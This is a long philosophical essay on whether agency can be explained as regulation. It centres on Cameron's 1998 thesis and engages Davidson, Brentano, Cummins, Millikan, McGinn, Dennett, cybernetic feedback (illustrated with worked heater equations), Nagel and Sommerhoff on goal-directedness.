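# Can Agency Be Explained as Regulation?

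## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Agency is the capacity to act, as someone does when walking downstairs but not when falling down them. Most philosophers who try to explain this difference start with human beings and their minds. A less common approach starts with regulation, the process of bringing a state to or near a goal state, or keeping it there, despite disturbances. A goal state is the state, or range of states, that regulation tends towards, such as 20 °C in a heated room. On this approach, acting for a goal is the same kind of process as regulating, and human action is a very complicated case of it. *The Naturalisation of Intentionality and Rationality Using Systems* (Cameron 1998), a postgraduate (M.Litt.) thesis at Glasgow University, argues for this view at length.

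Cameron compares two events in the same car. The driver sees that the fuel gauge reads low, trusts it, knows what petrol is for, and pulls into a filling station. Meanwhile, without the driver knowing, the heat of the engine varies with the speed of the car and the slope of the road, and a thermostat in the cooling system compensates. As the water gets hotter, a valve lifts, more water flows round the engine, and the temperature stays fairly constant.

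Nearly everyone would say that the driver acted and the valve merely opened, but it is harder to say why. Each event was a response to a change in circumstances, helped to keep the car running, and had ordinary physical causes. Cameron thinks that the thermostat was the agent of the valve's opening and that the driver had no agency in it, although the car's designers had delegated the job to the device.

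### The standard theory of action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* divides philosophers' usual answer into a standard conception of action and a standard theory. According to the conception, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one true description, meaning that the agent did it on purpose under that description. Suppose a woman comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar she doesn't know is there. On the usual reading, this is one event with three descriptions. She flipped the switch and lit the room on purpose, but she did not alert the burglar on purpose. Alerting him is still something she did, because the same movement was intentional under the other two descriptions. If her arm had struck the switch in her sleep, the movement would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

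The theory also makes a causal claim, which goes back to the American philosopher Donald Davidson. In 1963 he argued that an action is both explained and caused by a "primary reason", a desire for some end paired with a belief that the action will serve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates the argument with Larry, who goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that the barber sells it. Either pair would make sense of the trip, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that only causation can distinguish the reason Larry acted on from the one he merely had. Later philosophers added intentions between the reason and the movement, because a person can want clean teeth and believe that a dentist would provide them, yet not go for years. They also require the mental states to cause the movement in the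 right way, because a desire can cause the movement it calls for by a fluke.

This gives the expected result for the car. The driver's desire to keep going and belief that the filling station sells petrol cause the turn of the wheel, so the turn is an action. The valve has no beliefs or desires, so nothing it does is an action.

This answer excludes some creatures from agency, and how many depends on what a creature needs in order to have a belief. Davidson came to think that it needs language, which would mean that only humans are agents. Most defenders of the theory require only internal states with the right content, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still considers it too demanding for simple organisms if it is meant to cover all agency rather than one important kind. *Agency* (Pacherie 2026) attributes the problem to taking human intentional action as the model, which makes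 it difficult to give a positive account of anything more elementary.

A definition of agency can exclude the valve without requiring language. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) imagines a bee that senses nectar and keeps trying to fly to it whatever stands in the way. The sensing sets off the flying directly. The bee has no desire, which O'Brien describes roughly as a state that represents a way things could be and motivates behaviour that would bring it about. On her account, an intentional agent needs desires and some independence from those that biology or a designer gave it. Her imagined cat, which stops pursuing a pigeon when a dog appears, plausibly qualifies, but the thermostat clearly does not.

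### Davidson's criterion

Davidson stated the standard conception of agency in a 1971 essay. In the wording Cameron gives, a man is the agent of an act "if what he does can be described ...". This criterion works well for its purpose, which is to distinguish what a person does from what happens to them. But it starts with someone who can already act intentionally and doesn't explain how anything comes to have that ability. It also assumes that agency consists only of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* remarks that Davidson always used the word on that assumption. Someone asking whether a thermostat acts therefore learns from the criterion only that the thermostat would have to intend something.

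Other philosophers reject the assumption. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and their actions* (1998), hold that some human actions are not intentional under any description, and that some agents are inanimate. *On Action and Integration* (2025) examines Hyman's theory that an action is the causing of a change by a substance, and that human action is the kind that results from the integrated working of a person's cognitive and motor systems. On this theory the valve would count as an agent, and so, presumably, would acid acting on a copper plate.

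Cameron is interested only in changes that a thing brings about and that are in some sense for that thing. He sets aside the chemist's use of "agent" for the active ingredient in a reaction, and the botanist's remark that the wind is an agent of pollination. He therefore amends Davidson's line in two places, replacing "a man" with "an entity" and requiring that the act be intentional "for that entity".

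He calls the amendment slight, but it changes what "intentional" means. As long as the subject is a man, the word can keep its everyday meaning of "on purpose". It can't once valves are among the candidates. The criterion then depends on the word "for", because what a thing does is intentional for it if the resulting change serves its goals. A critic can accept Davidson's criterion in full and still deny that anything is ever *for* a valve.

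### Aboutness and the mental

"Intentional" also has a technical sense, and the two are easy to confuse. A belief that the shop is shut is about the shop, and a fear of dogs is about dogs. Philosophers call this property intentionality, or "aboutness". Franz Brentano made it central to the philosophy of mind in 1874. According to Cameron, Brentano held that all mental phenomena are about something and nothing else is, so aboutness distinguishes the mental from the physical. Cameron also attributes to him the stronger conclusion that mental properties are irreducible and materialism is false, because the objects of thought involve propositions and propositions are not material things.

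An irreducibly mental state is a state, such as a purpose or a desire, that no one can explain in non-mental terms. Some philosophers think there are such states. Richard Taylor, whom Cameron quotes as an opponent, wrote in 1966 that purpose is as basic a category as cause and effect and that neither reduces to the other. The claim that aboutness is the mark of the mental implies irreducibility only with a further premise, such as that no arrangement of physical parts could amount to one thing's being about another. Without such a premise, aboutness could be like metabolism, which only living things have but which biochemists explain in chemical terms.

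Cameron disputes the claim that only minds have aboutness. He says the position of the valve represents the temperature of the water for the device. If he is right, the thermostat in an ordinary car has aboutness, and Brentano put the boundary in the wrong place. The obvious reply is that the valve's position merely varies with the temperature, as the depth of a puddle varies with the rain, and that only people who know how thermostats work do any representing. To answer this, Cameron will have to appeal to what the valve's position does inside the device, since a puddle's depth does not regulate anything.

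He also holds that agency, action and intentionality are logically connected, so that an argument about one is an argument about the others. There is some reason to doubt this, because a state could be about the temperature without anyone or anything having done something on purpose. Showing that a thermostat has such a state would not by itself show that it acts on purpose.

### Functions, and what has them

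Cameron uses functional explanation to explain agency without irreducibly mental states. A functional explanation accounts for a system's capacity by what its parts contribute to it, whatever those parts are made of. In the usual example, a body can deliver oxygen to its tissues partly because the heart pumps blood, and this explanation would still work if the heart were not made of muscle.

Philosophers disagree about what makes pumping the heart's *function*, as opposed to one more thing that it does. Robert Cummins gave one answer in 1975, and Cameron adopts it. In Cummins's scheme, x functions as a φ in a system s, relative to an account A of how s is able to ψ, if and only if two conditions hold:

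- x is able to φ in s;
- A adequately explains the ability of s to ψ, and does so partly by citing the ability of x to φ.

If x is the heart, s the circulation, φ pumping and ψ the delivery of oxygen, then the heart functions as a pump relative to A, an account of how the circulation delivers oxygen. The heart functions as a source of noise relative to a different account, of how doctors detect a leaking valve with a stethoscope. Functions of this sort are contributions to a capacity, and there are as many of them as there are capacities worth explaining.

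Ruth Millikan gives a historical answer. A thing has a "proper function" if, roughly, it is a copy of earlier things that did the same job and it exists partly because they did it. Hearts exist now partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped animals survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore a selected effect, meaning an effect of a trait that explains why selection preserved the trait. The thumping noise hearts make is not a selected effect, because it doesn't explain why selection preserved hearts.

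The two notions of function differ in awkward cases. A heart that has stopped can no longer pump, so Cummins's definition, read strictly, implies that it has lost its function, whereas on Millikan's view it still has the function but is failing to perform it. Millikan also holds that an accidental double of a mammal, alike in every part but with no ancestors, would have a heart with no proper function. For Cummins, that heart would have the same function as any other.

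Cameron defines function as Cummins does and uses Millikan to explain the history of natural functions. He doesn't rely on Millikan alone because, he says, an artificial pump in his own chest would have a function but not a proper one. This is a poor example, and the accidental double would have been a better one. In the passage he quotes, Millikan also allows proper functions to things that a prior device produces in order to get a job done, which seems to cover pumps made by engineers. Cameron himself grants a gyroscope a proper function because of its design history.

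The artificial pump does illustrate what philosophers call alternative realisation, in which different materials perform the same function. Cameron's argument depends on a related term, functional isomorphism. Two descriptions are functionally isomorphic when their functional roles match one to one in a way that preserves the causal relations among them. If f is the matching, then role a brings about role b in the first description exactly when f(a) brings about f(b) in the second. For example, a heart's chamber fills, its muscle contracts and blood leaves, and these roles correspond, in the same causal order, to those in a mechanical pump, where a cylinder fills, a piston advances and fluid leaves.

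Cameron takes the idea of isomorphism from Hilary Putnam but defines it by replacement: two components are isomorphic if either can replace the other without changing what the larger system can do. This test works for hearts but less well for his main claim, because nobody can remove a driver's agency and put regulation in its place. He needs to match roles instead, and a match is only as informative as the lists of roles being compared. For example, chess and boxing are isomorphic if each is described only as a contest between two opponents that produces a winner.

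### Cameron's proposal

Cameron claims that agency is functionally isomorphic to regulation. Agents and regulators (the parts or systems that do the regulating) both register changes in their surroundings and act on them to reach or maintain their goal states. He concludes that what engineers know about regulators also holds for agents, and that simple organisms and thermostats are very modest agents. He presents this as a repair to accounts like Davidson's, which explain action by desire and belief but leave desire itself unexplained, as what Cameron calls "an explanatory dangler".

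The complaint is fair, but it does not show that the standard theory is false, since a theory can correctly identify a cause without explaining where the cause came from. Cameron also has to meet the standard he sets. He says that regulation depends on goals, so unless he can account for goals, he will have replaced one dangler with another. He answers that evolution accounts for the goals of organisms, and designers account for those of artefacts.

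A functional definition of agency need not count thermostats as agents. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agency by function and is open to artificial agents, but it treats the ability to model what the outcomes of one's actions would be as essential. A valve that lifts when the water is hot does not model these outcomes, so it is not an agent under this definition.

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing different questions. One is what agency consists in, that is, what must be true of a thing for it to act. Another is how agents came to exist. Engineers produced the thermostat, while evolution, upbringing and driving lessons produced the driver. Someone who answers the first question with the second, by saying that a thing acts because an earlier agent gave it a purpose, must then explain the earlier agent, which starts a regress of designers. Cummins's account of functions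 separates the two questions, but Millikan's makes a thing's history part of what it is to have a function.

The remaining question is who may attribute agency, and on what grounds. The philosopher Daniel Dennett allows anyone to do so whenever it helps to predict behaviour, while most defenders of the standard theory insist that the system must actually have the right internal states. Cameron is a realist about representations, the states of an agent that track the world and help to cause its action, but he treats goals as tools that a theorist uses to describe a system as an agent. On his view, the valve in an engine's thermostat really does track the temperature of the water, but the goal of keeping the engine cool is part of a theory that explains what the valve does.

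## The regress of designers

Cameron starts with thermostats and bacteria because he thinks that starting with people leads either to an endless series or to a mystery. His abstract gives the argument in a sentence. Philosophers who explain complex, conscious human agency "from the top down" must either trace it to an agency that designed it or accept that human minds cannot grasp how a brain produces consciousness. The British philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, had argued in 1989 that they cannot. In steps, Cameron's argument is:

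1. Human beings and all other agents consist of the same matter as everything else, and their agency has an explanation in material terms.
2. A top-down explanation starts with complex human agency instead of deriving it from something simpler.
3. Such an explanation must either trace human agency to an agent that designed it or leave its basis in the brain a mystery.
4. A designer is an agent, so tracing agency to a designer leaves the designer's agency to explain.
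5. Calling something a mystery does not explain it.
6. Therefore, an explanation of human agency has to start from something simpler.

Most of the argument depends on premise 3, which allows only two options.

### How the regress can end

An engineer's choice of temperature can explain why a car's thermostat opens at 88 °C. But an artefact's agency, in Cameron's words, "depends on other agency that requires explanation", and the engineer is an agent too. If an earlier designer accounts for the engineer's purposes, a still earlier one must account for that designer's, and so on.

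We can explain one thing's ability by another's. A cow can live on grass because microbes in its gut break down cellulose. But an endless series of microbes inside microbes would not explain how *anything* breaks down cellulose. In the same way, designers can explain particular agents but not agency in general.

If we trace an agent's designer, then that designer's designer, and so on, there are only four possible outcomes. If every agent in the series has a designer, the series either goes on forever or returns to an agent already in it. If some agent has no designer, either nothing explains its agency or something that is not an agent does.

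In an infinite series, every agent has a designer that explains it. A follower of Hume might think this is enough, since on Hume's view explaining each member of a series explains the whole. The usual reply is that every agent in the series gets its purposes from another agent, which doesn't explain how there came to be any purposes in the first place. The series would also need agents to exist at times when, as far as anyone knows, there were none. Cameron assumes that billions of years passed between the big bang and the first life on Earth.

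A circle of designers would require an agent to design its own designer. Since designers have to exist before the things they design, this seems impossible without time travel. People do shape each other's purposes, as spouses often do, but only because each already has some. A being that designed itself would be a circle of one and would face the same difficulty.

The traditional religious answer is an unexplained first agent, and it is at least consistent. A theist can say that God exists necessarily and so needs no designer. Cameron rules this out by assumption, since his premise 1 is that all agency has a material explanation. He claims only that a naturalist should assume nothing that physical causes can't explain, not that he has shown there is no purpose beyond the physical world. An opponent who rejects premise 1 can therefore stop the regress at a first agent, but has to give up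 explaining agency in general.

Cameron takes the remaining option, which is to end the regress with an origin that is not an agent. He holds that accidents of chemistry produced the first living things, which then evolved into complex agents with goals. He calls an event an accident if a theorist can find no causal predecessor for it. Such an event may still have had a cause, and it obeyed the laws of physics, but no agent intended it. Much later, according to Cameron, cooperative humans developed languages, used them to attribute beliefs to one another, and came to think of the mind as a thing. In his account, the mind–body problem came last, as a product of human theorising.

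The vocabulary of biology can make it seem harder to end the regress this way than it is. Cameron writes of "programmes encoded in DNA", but he points out that in human affairs a programme implies a programmer. He denies that any agent produced the code in DNA, so when he calls it a programme, he can mean only that an organism's growth follows a regular pattern.

However, a defender of the standard theory can end the regress where Cameron does. On Davidson's theory, agency consists in having reasons that cause what one does. This does not require that anyone designed creatures with reasons, so a Davidsonian can say that they evolved from creatures without any. Cameron's history is easier to believe, because the step from non-agents to agents is shorter if the first agent was something like a bacterium. But that does not show that other philosophers are committed to a designer.

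### McGinn's mystery

McGinn asks how a collection of nerve cells, none of which feels anything, can produce experience. He is sure that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this, but he thinks people can never discover what P is. He calls this limitation cognitive closure. A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot let it grasp that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real.

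McGinn rules out the possible routes to P one at a time. Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. It also limits people to concepts of the kinds of experience they have themselves. McGinn argues that if scientists understood how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, they would know what that experience is like, which he thinks is impossible. So even a solution for human beings would not be general.

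Looking at the brain does not help either. The senses present things as laid out in space, and McGinn can't imagine any spatial property that would explain why a brain is conscious. Scientists often infer things they cannot perceive, but he thinks they form the new concepts by extending what they do perceive. For instance, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining very small versions of familiar objects. They only ever need more physical properties to explain physical observations, so this sort of inference will never lead them to P.

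The step about inference seems weakest to methodical doubters because some physics concepts look very unlike anything people perceive, and McGinn grants that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither perception nor introspection. The title of a reply, *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), denies that one kind of limit implies the other.

Even if McGinn is right, his argument gives Cameron less than he needs, because it concerns consciousness rather than agency. McGinn says people are good at understanding action in terms of belief and desire, which is how the standard theory explains it. In a footnote he mentions Noam Chomsky's suggestion that the causes of behaviour might also be beyond human understanding, but he thinks the mind–body problem is a different level of mystery.

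McGinn's argument rules out reaching P from the study of the brain as firmly as from the study of experience. If it is sound, we cannot explain consciousness by starting with bacteria and working up to people, or by starting with people. Cameron says explaining consciousness is not a subject of his thesis, and he relies on Daniel Dennett's account where he needs one. He has set McGinn's problem aside, which a philosopher who starts with human action could also do.

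McGinn's position doesn't lead back to a designer either. He compares the temptation to explain consciousness by a miracle with creationism, which was an understandable response to complex organisms before the theory of evolution. He has no such theory for consciousness, but he argues that a natural explanation must exist, even if no human can understand it.

### Three meanings of "top-down"

The phrase "top-down" makes premise 3 look more plausible than it is. Dennett (1994), in *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, distinguished several meanings of the phrase, some about research methods and others about models. Three meanings matter for Cameron's argument.

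An explanation can be top-down because it starts with the most complex case, as Davidson's starts with people who have reasons, or because it cites a designer who planned the thing before it existed. *Explaining Top-Down Minds from the Bottom Up*, a review of a later book by Dennett, uses the phrase in the second sense when it contrasts design by foresight with evolution by blind trial and error.

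Philosophers use "top-down" for causation by a whole on its parts. The neuroscientist Roger Sperry's stock example was a wheel rolling downhill, which carries its molecules along regardless of what they would have done separately. The philosopher Helen Steward uses this kind of causation in her account of agency. According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi, 2026), the idea is attractive because it promises a mechanism by which the agent itself, rather than some event inside the agent, causes an action.

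None of these implies either of the others. Davidson starts with people and cites no designer. A watchmaker designs a watch, but the parts of the watch explain what the whole does. Steward's claim is about what happens when an agent acts, so it leaves open who or what made the agent. A philosopher could make the same claim about a cat. The shared label doesn't show that starting with complex agents commits anyone to a designer or a mystery, so Premise 3 needs a separate reason for that.

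### Homunculi that get simpler

There is also a well-known counterexample, now known as homuncular functionalism. A homunculus is a little person whom a theorist imagines inside the head, looking at what the senses deliver and deciding what to do. This fails as an explanation of intelligence, because the little person would need another one inside its own head. But in 1978 Dennett defended a use of homunculi that avoids the problem, and the American philosopher William Lycan also defended this approach.

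Dennett (2008), in *Competition in the brain*, quotes his original description of the method. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English begins by dividing the job among parts that evaluate, remember, discriminate and oversee. These parts are homunculi, since each has a task that seems to call for intelligence. The programmer then divides each part into several less clever ones, until a simple machine can do the remaining tasks, such as picking the larger of two numbers. In remarks that Big Think published, Dennett compares the method to a set of Russian dolls and stresses that the regress is finite.

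The regress of homunculi is finite because the homunculi get less clever. Suppose we rate the cleverness each one's task requires with a whole number, where 0 means that a simple machine can do it. If every division produces only homunculi with lower numbers than the one divided, a homunculus at level *n* is reduced to simple machines after at most *n* rounds of division. A regress of designers has no such guarantee of ending, because a designer need not be simpler than its product and is usually more complicated. The guarantee for homunculi holds only if each division produces simpler parts, which doesn't happen when a theorist divides a mind into a memory, a pair of eyes and a part that understands everything.

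Homuncular functionalism therefore starts at the top, with a whole mind, and needs no designer. Dennett's example includes a programmer, but the explanation of how the computer answers questions cites the computer's parts, not the programmer. That explanation would be just as good if the same computer had come about by accident.

McGinn would say that this leaves consciousness out. He counts functionalism, the view that causal role links mental states to brain states, among the failed solutions to the mind–body problem. He argues that if the concept of pain implied that pain is a causal role, it would be amazing that anyone ever found the problem puzzling. If he is right, dividing a mind into simpler parts fails to explain consciousness, but it could still explain how a person pursues a goal.

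The dilemma therefore leaves out another option. Philosophers can start with human agency, analyse it into parts that are not agents, and leave the origin of those parts to biologists. Cameron may still be right to begin with simple cases, since a theory that begins with people may treat language or foresight as essential to agency when they are only features of human agency. But this is a much weaker reason to prefer his method than the impossibility of any other would be.

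The two methods may end up fairly close. Dennett still thinks his 1978 account is basically right, but in 2008 he said he had stopped dividing the mind into simpler homunculi at least one step too early. He had pictured the simplest homunculi as components in a computer, which get electricity whatever they do. He now thought neurons were different, because they are living cells that compete for energy and raw materials, and those that gain influence in the brain's networks do best. He called them "highly competent agents", though not conscious in any rich sense. Dennett's analysis of the human mind thus ends with single cells acting to stay alive, which is roughly where Cameron's account of agency begins, though someone still has to explain how a cell does this.

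### Planning, initiation and boundaries

Other regresses threaten theories of agency, and regulation answers some better than others. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described one in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Suppose an act is intelligent only if the agent first thinks about how to do it. That thinking is also an act, which people can do intelligently or stupidly. To be intelligent, it would need earlier thinking, and so on, so nobody could ever begin.

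Regulation is a good answer to this regress. A thermostat responds appropriately to hot water without having planned to, so an appropriate response doesn't always need an earlier act of planning. This doesn't make the thermostat intelligent, but it removes the assumption that started the regress. Cameron also has to avoid reintroducing prior acts under another name. He holds that computing is something an agent does, so if he explained human acts as the results of computations in the brain, he would be explaining acts by earlier acts. He avoids this by denying that the brain is a computer.

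A different regress concerns what starts an act. When someone raises an arm, the muscles contract because of activity in motor neurons, which results from activity in the motor cortex, which has earlier causes. Ohmura and colleagues ask which of these events is the beginning of the act. Putting an "I" somewhere in the chain only raises the question of what sets off the "I", and leads to what they call "infinite homunculi". They don't think it helps that brain processes run in loops, since loops are common throughout nature and have no obvious starting point.

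We can use a regulatory account to pick out the loops that matter, those that keep some state near a goal, but not to find where in the loop the act begins. The valve opened because the water got hotter, and the water got hotter because the car was climbing a hill. Cameron thinks people's acts likewise follow from the state of the world and the state of the agent. He still calls each act spontaneous, because it responds to an event that the agent could not predict. But when a driver brakes for a dog that runs out, the fact that the driver could not have predicted the dog has no bearing on whether the braking began with the driver.

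Some philosophers think agency requires more than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which agents can start an action for no reason and without any prior intention, so no account of their mental states could capture this power. Regulation does not supply it either. Ohmura and colleagues try to supply something like it by adding a second level to the system. The states at this level are coarse-grained, meaning each covers many detailed physical states, as "warm" covers many arrangements of molecules.

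A coarse-grained state normally cannot change unless the physical details change too, so it is hard to see how it could be an earlier cause of those details. Ohmura and colleagues argue that a system can combine several coarse-grained functions, and that the sequence which determines the combination can follow its own laws. Feedback control then moves the physical states towards whatever target the higher level has set. They identify the higher-level process with the "I" that starts an act, but say it needs prior events, such as experiences. Their proposal distinguishes some causes as the agent's own, but it does not provide a cause that has no earlier causes.

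Another reply is that it is a mistake to look for an initiator inside the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts David Velleman's proposal that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays the role of the agent. Alfred Mele objected that desires do not deliberate, decide or act, and that the agent is the human being who does. A regulatory account can agree with Mele, since it attributes the regulating to a whole system. There is then no further initiator to find, but the question of what inside the person initiates action is set aside, not answered.

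Cameron treats responsibility in a similar way. Galen Strawson argued in 1986 that people act as they do because of how they are, and since they cannot be truly responsible for how they are, they cannot be truly responsible for what they do. To be responsible for their own characters, they would have had to choose them, and they would have made that choice on the basis of an earlier character. Cameron replies that being responsible for a choice does not require being responsible for the person who made it. He imagines a mother who brings up a child without any sense of responsibility. She is partly responsible for the person the child becomes, but that person's later actions are still their own. Strawson could say that this is only causal responsibility, and Cameron largely agrees, since he thinks communities attribute blame and desert by their own customs.

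Another regress concerns where an agent ends and its surroundings begin. Ohmura and colleagues report an argument by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues (2009) that an agent must distinguish itself from its environment. If it needed another agent to draw the line, that agent would need a third to draw its own, and so on. This is awkward for Cameron, who defines an entity as anything that "we may distinguish and describe", and says that distinguishing and describing are acts of agents. In a car, for example, one theorist might treat the thermostat as the agent and another the whole cooling system.

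Cameron could reply that only the description depends on a theorist. The metal of the valve was distinct from the water before anyone described either, and a person can describe a valve without anybody first describing that person. This reply stops the regress, but it does not settle which of the many distinct things in an engine is the agent.

He has a better answer for living things, taken from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A living cell makes the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, so it draws its own boundary by maintaining itself. But this answer relies on self-maintenance, not regulation, and it does not extend to artefacts. A factory made the thermostat's casing, and the thermostat does nothing to maintain it.

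## How regulation works as a causal loop

Cameron can use regulation to explain acting for a goal only if regulation involves no purpose that still needs explaining. We can check this by tracing how cruise control keeps a car at the speed the driver has chosen. Suppose the driver has set it to 65 miles per hour and the road starts to climb.

1. The hill, which is the disturbance, slows the car to 62.
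2. A sensor converts the rotation of the wheels into an electrical signal.
3. A comparator subtracts the sensed speed from the set speed, which gives an error of 3.
4. The error signal opens the throttle, so the engine gets more fuel.
5. The car speeds up, the sensor registers the change, and the error shrinks.

The fifth step leads back to the second, which makes the process a loop. The feedback is negative because the response opposes the error. If the car runs too fast down the other side of the hill, the same parts cut the fuel.

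The device registers only speed. As *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* points out, it can't detect the hill, a headwind, a heavy trailer or a fouled spark plug, yet it corrects for all of them. It keeps the speed steady by varying the fuel supply, so the driver can predict when the car will arrive but not how much petrol it will burn.

Some regulators have no separate part for each step. In the Watt governor, which regulated the speed of steam engines, two balls hang on arms from a spindle that the engine turns. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and close a valve, which reduces the flow of steam. Weinberger notes in *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) that the angle of the arms both measures the speed and adjusts the steam, and that nothing inside the governor corresponds to a desired speed.

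### A heater in numbers

An idealised heater shows how much difference a loop makes. Let *d* be the temperature a room would have with the heater off, *u* the number of degrees the heater adds, and *y* the resulting temperature. The dial is set to *r*, and the heater adds *K* degrees for every degree by which the room falls short of *r*. Then:

y = u + d

u = K(r − y)

Putting the second equation into the first gives y = K(r − y) + d, and solving for *y* gives:

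y = (Kr + d)/(1 + K)

Suppose *r* is 20 and *K* is 9. On a mild day, when *d* is 5, the heater adds 13.5 degrees and the room settles at 18.5. On a cold day, when *d* is −5, the heater adds 22.5 degrees and the room settles at 17.5. The disturbance differs by 10 degrees between the two days, but the room temperature differs by only 1. If the heater had stayed at its mild-day output on the cold day, the room would have fallen to 8.5.

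The room never reaches 20, because this heater adds heat only in response to an error. A higher *K* makes the shortfall smaller but does not remove it. Weinberger makes the same point about the governor. The engine settles at a slightly different speed for each workload, although people usually describe the governor as holding the speed constant. To remove the shortfall, engineers use integral control, which adds up past errors and keeps changing the output until the error is zero. A heater with integral control would settle at exactly 20 on both days, adding 15 degrees on one and 25 on the other.

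The causation can look mysterious because the two equations describe only the state in which the loop settles, where the temperature depends on the heater and the heater depends on the temperature. Suppose that *d* drops suddenly from 5 to −5, so that the room falls at once to 8.5, and that every minute the heater moves a twentieth of the way towards the output that the second equation requires. The room then warms to 13, 15.25 and about 16.4 in the next three minutes, and approaches 17.5. Each temperature affects the heater's next output, which then affects the next temperature. Cameron calls this kind of causation "circular (or spiral)", and "spiral" is the better word because every cause comes before its effect.

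The heater responds to the present setting of its dial, not to a future state in which the goal is met. In the example, the room is never at 20 °C on either day, so a future temperature of 20 °C can't cause the heating.

How quickly the heater responds also matters. If it moved the whole way to the required output every minute, the room would go from 8.5 °C to 98.5 °C, and a minute later it would be below absolute zero. No real heater could do this, but real feedback systems can also overshoot by more each time.

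### The 1943 paper

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes this pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. These patients seem normal at rest. But when one of them lifts a glass of water to drink, the patient's hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The paper suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

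The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Its main proposal is a classification of behaviour that applies to both machines and organisms.

The classification starts with the source of energy. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for its response, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when a bird soars. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a final condition, such as a torpedo hitting a ship. A clock's behaviour is orderly but not purposeful, because it does not move towards a final condition. Some purposeful behaviour involves feedback, and some feedback behaviour is predictive. An amoeba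 follows the source it reacts to, but a cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also claim that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back". This seems inconsistent with their own classification, which includes purposeful behaviour without feedback. In one of their examples, a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct its aim using what it sees during the strike. They might answer that they require signals from the goal only "at some time", and that the snake saw the frog before it struck. But a signal that arrives before the movement can't carry information about an error in the movement. In another of their examples, someone has aimed a machine at a light that it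 can't detect, so it gets no signal from its goal at any time.

The claim makes more sense as a definition. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" ends by reserving the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. Teleology, or explanation by goals, was distrusted mainly because people thought it required causes that come after their effects, but an error signal comes before the response it produces. The definition usefully avoids that objection, but it can't show that the snake has no purpose.

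Richard Taylor attacked the paper, arguing that any purpose in such a machine is its designer's. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, similarly thinks it blurs the difference between a thing's own purposes and those someone has given it. Another difficulty is that if negative feedback were enough for purpose, there would be purposes nearly everywhere. Weinberger notes that even a simple pendulum has a negative feedback loop that stabilises it.

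### Persistence and plasticity

In his 1977 lectures, the American philosopher Ernest Nagel looked for a better test by comparing three accounts of what makes a process goal-directed. Okasha (2022) reviews these lectures in *Goal Attributions in Biology*.

On the first account, a process has a goal because an agent intends to achieve it. Nagel objected that this leaves out organisms that have no intentions, the parts of organisms, and machines. The philosopher Andrew Woodfield had tried to include such cases by counting a process as goal-directed if the inner state that produces it is enough like wanting. Nagel replied that when a tadpole develops into a frog, nothing in its genetic material is usefully like a desire.

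The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the second account, on which a process has a goal because an evolved program guides it to an endpoint. Nagel's counterexample was the knee jerk, which is programmed but doesn't seem goal-directed. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that the reflex lacks the persistence Nagel expected of a goal-directed process. Cameron disagrees with Nagel, since he thinks we can describe a knee jerk in terms of agency. Nagel also objected that we recognise goal-directed processes without seeing any program. Okasha rightly finds this unconvincing, because the way we recognise a process as goal-directed need not be what makes it goal-directed.

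Nagel favoured the third account, on which goal-directedness is a property a system has because of how its parts are organised. A goal-directed system is persistent, meaning that it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from its goal state, and plastic, meaning that it can reach that state by different routes or from different starting points. Nagel's example was the blood, which is about 90 per cent water. If the proportion rises or falls, the kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and the muscles change how fast they release water into it. The system is persistent because it corrects the effects of drinking and sweating, and plastic because it can return to 90 per cent from above or below.

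A marble in a bowl has both marks. It rolls back to the bottom after a nudge, and it can get there from any side. Nagel conceded that if these marks were enough, nearly every process would be goal-directed and the term would be useless, so he added a condition taken from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff.

### Directive correlation and the pendulum

Sommerhoff calls what goal-seeking systems do "directive correlation". A response is directively correlated with a disturbance if, over some range, it varies with the disturbance so that the two together produce the goal state. If the goal is a room between 17 °C and 19 °C, the heater achieves it by adding 13.5 degrees on the mild day and 22.5 on the cold one. If it swapped the two outputs, they would still vary with the weather, but the room would be at 27.5 °C on the mild day and 8.5 °C on the cold one.

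Sommerhoff also required the disturbance and the response to be causally independent, or "orthogonal", apart from the connection the regulator makes. The heater does not affect the weather, and without a thermostat the weather would not affect the heater's output. Any outdoor temperature could then occur with any output, so it takes a mechanism to explain why they match.

A pendulum seems to fail this condition. If someone pushes the bob aside, gravity pulls it back, and the strength of the pull along its path depends directly on how far the bob has moved. No separate mechanism matches the pull to the displacement. Sommerhoff therefore said that a pendulum seeks equilibrium rather than a goal.

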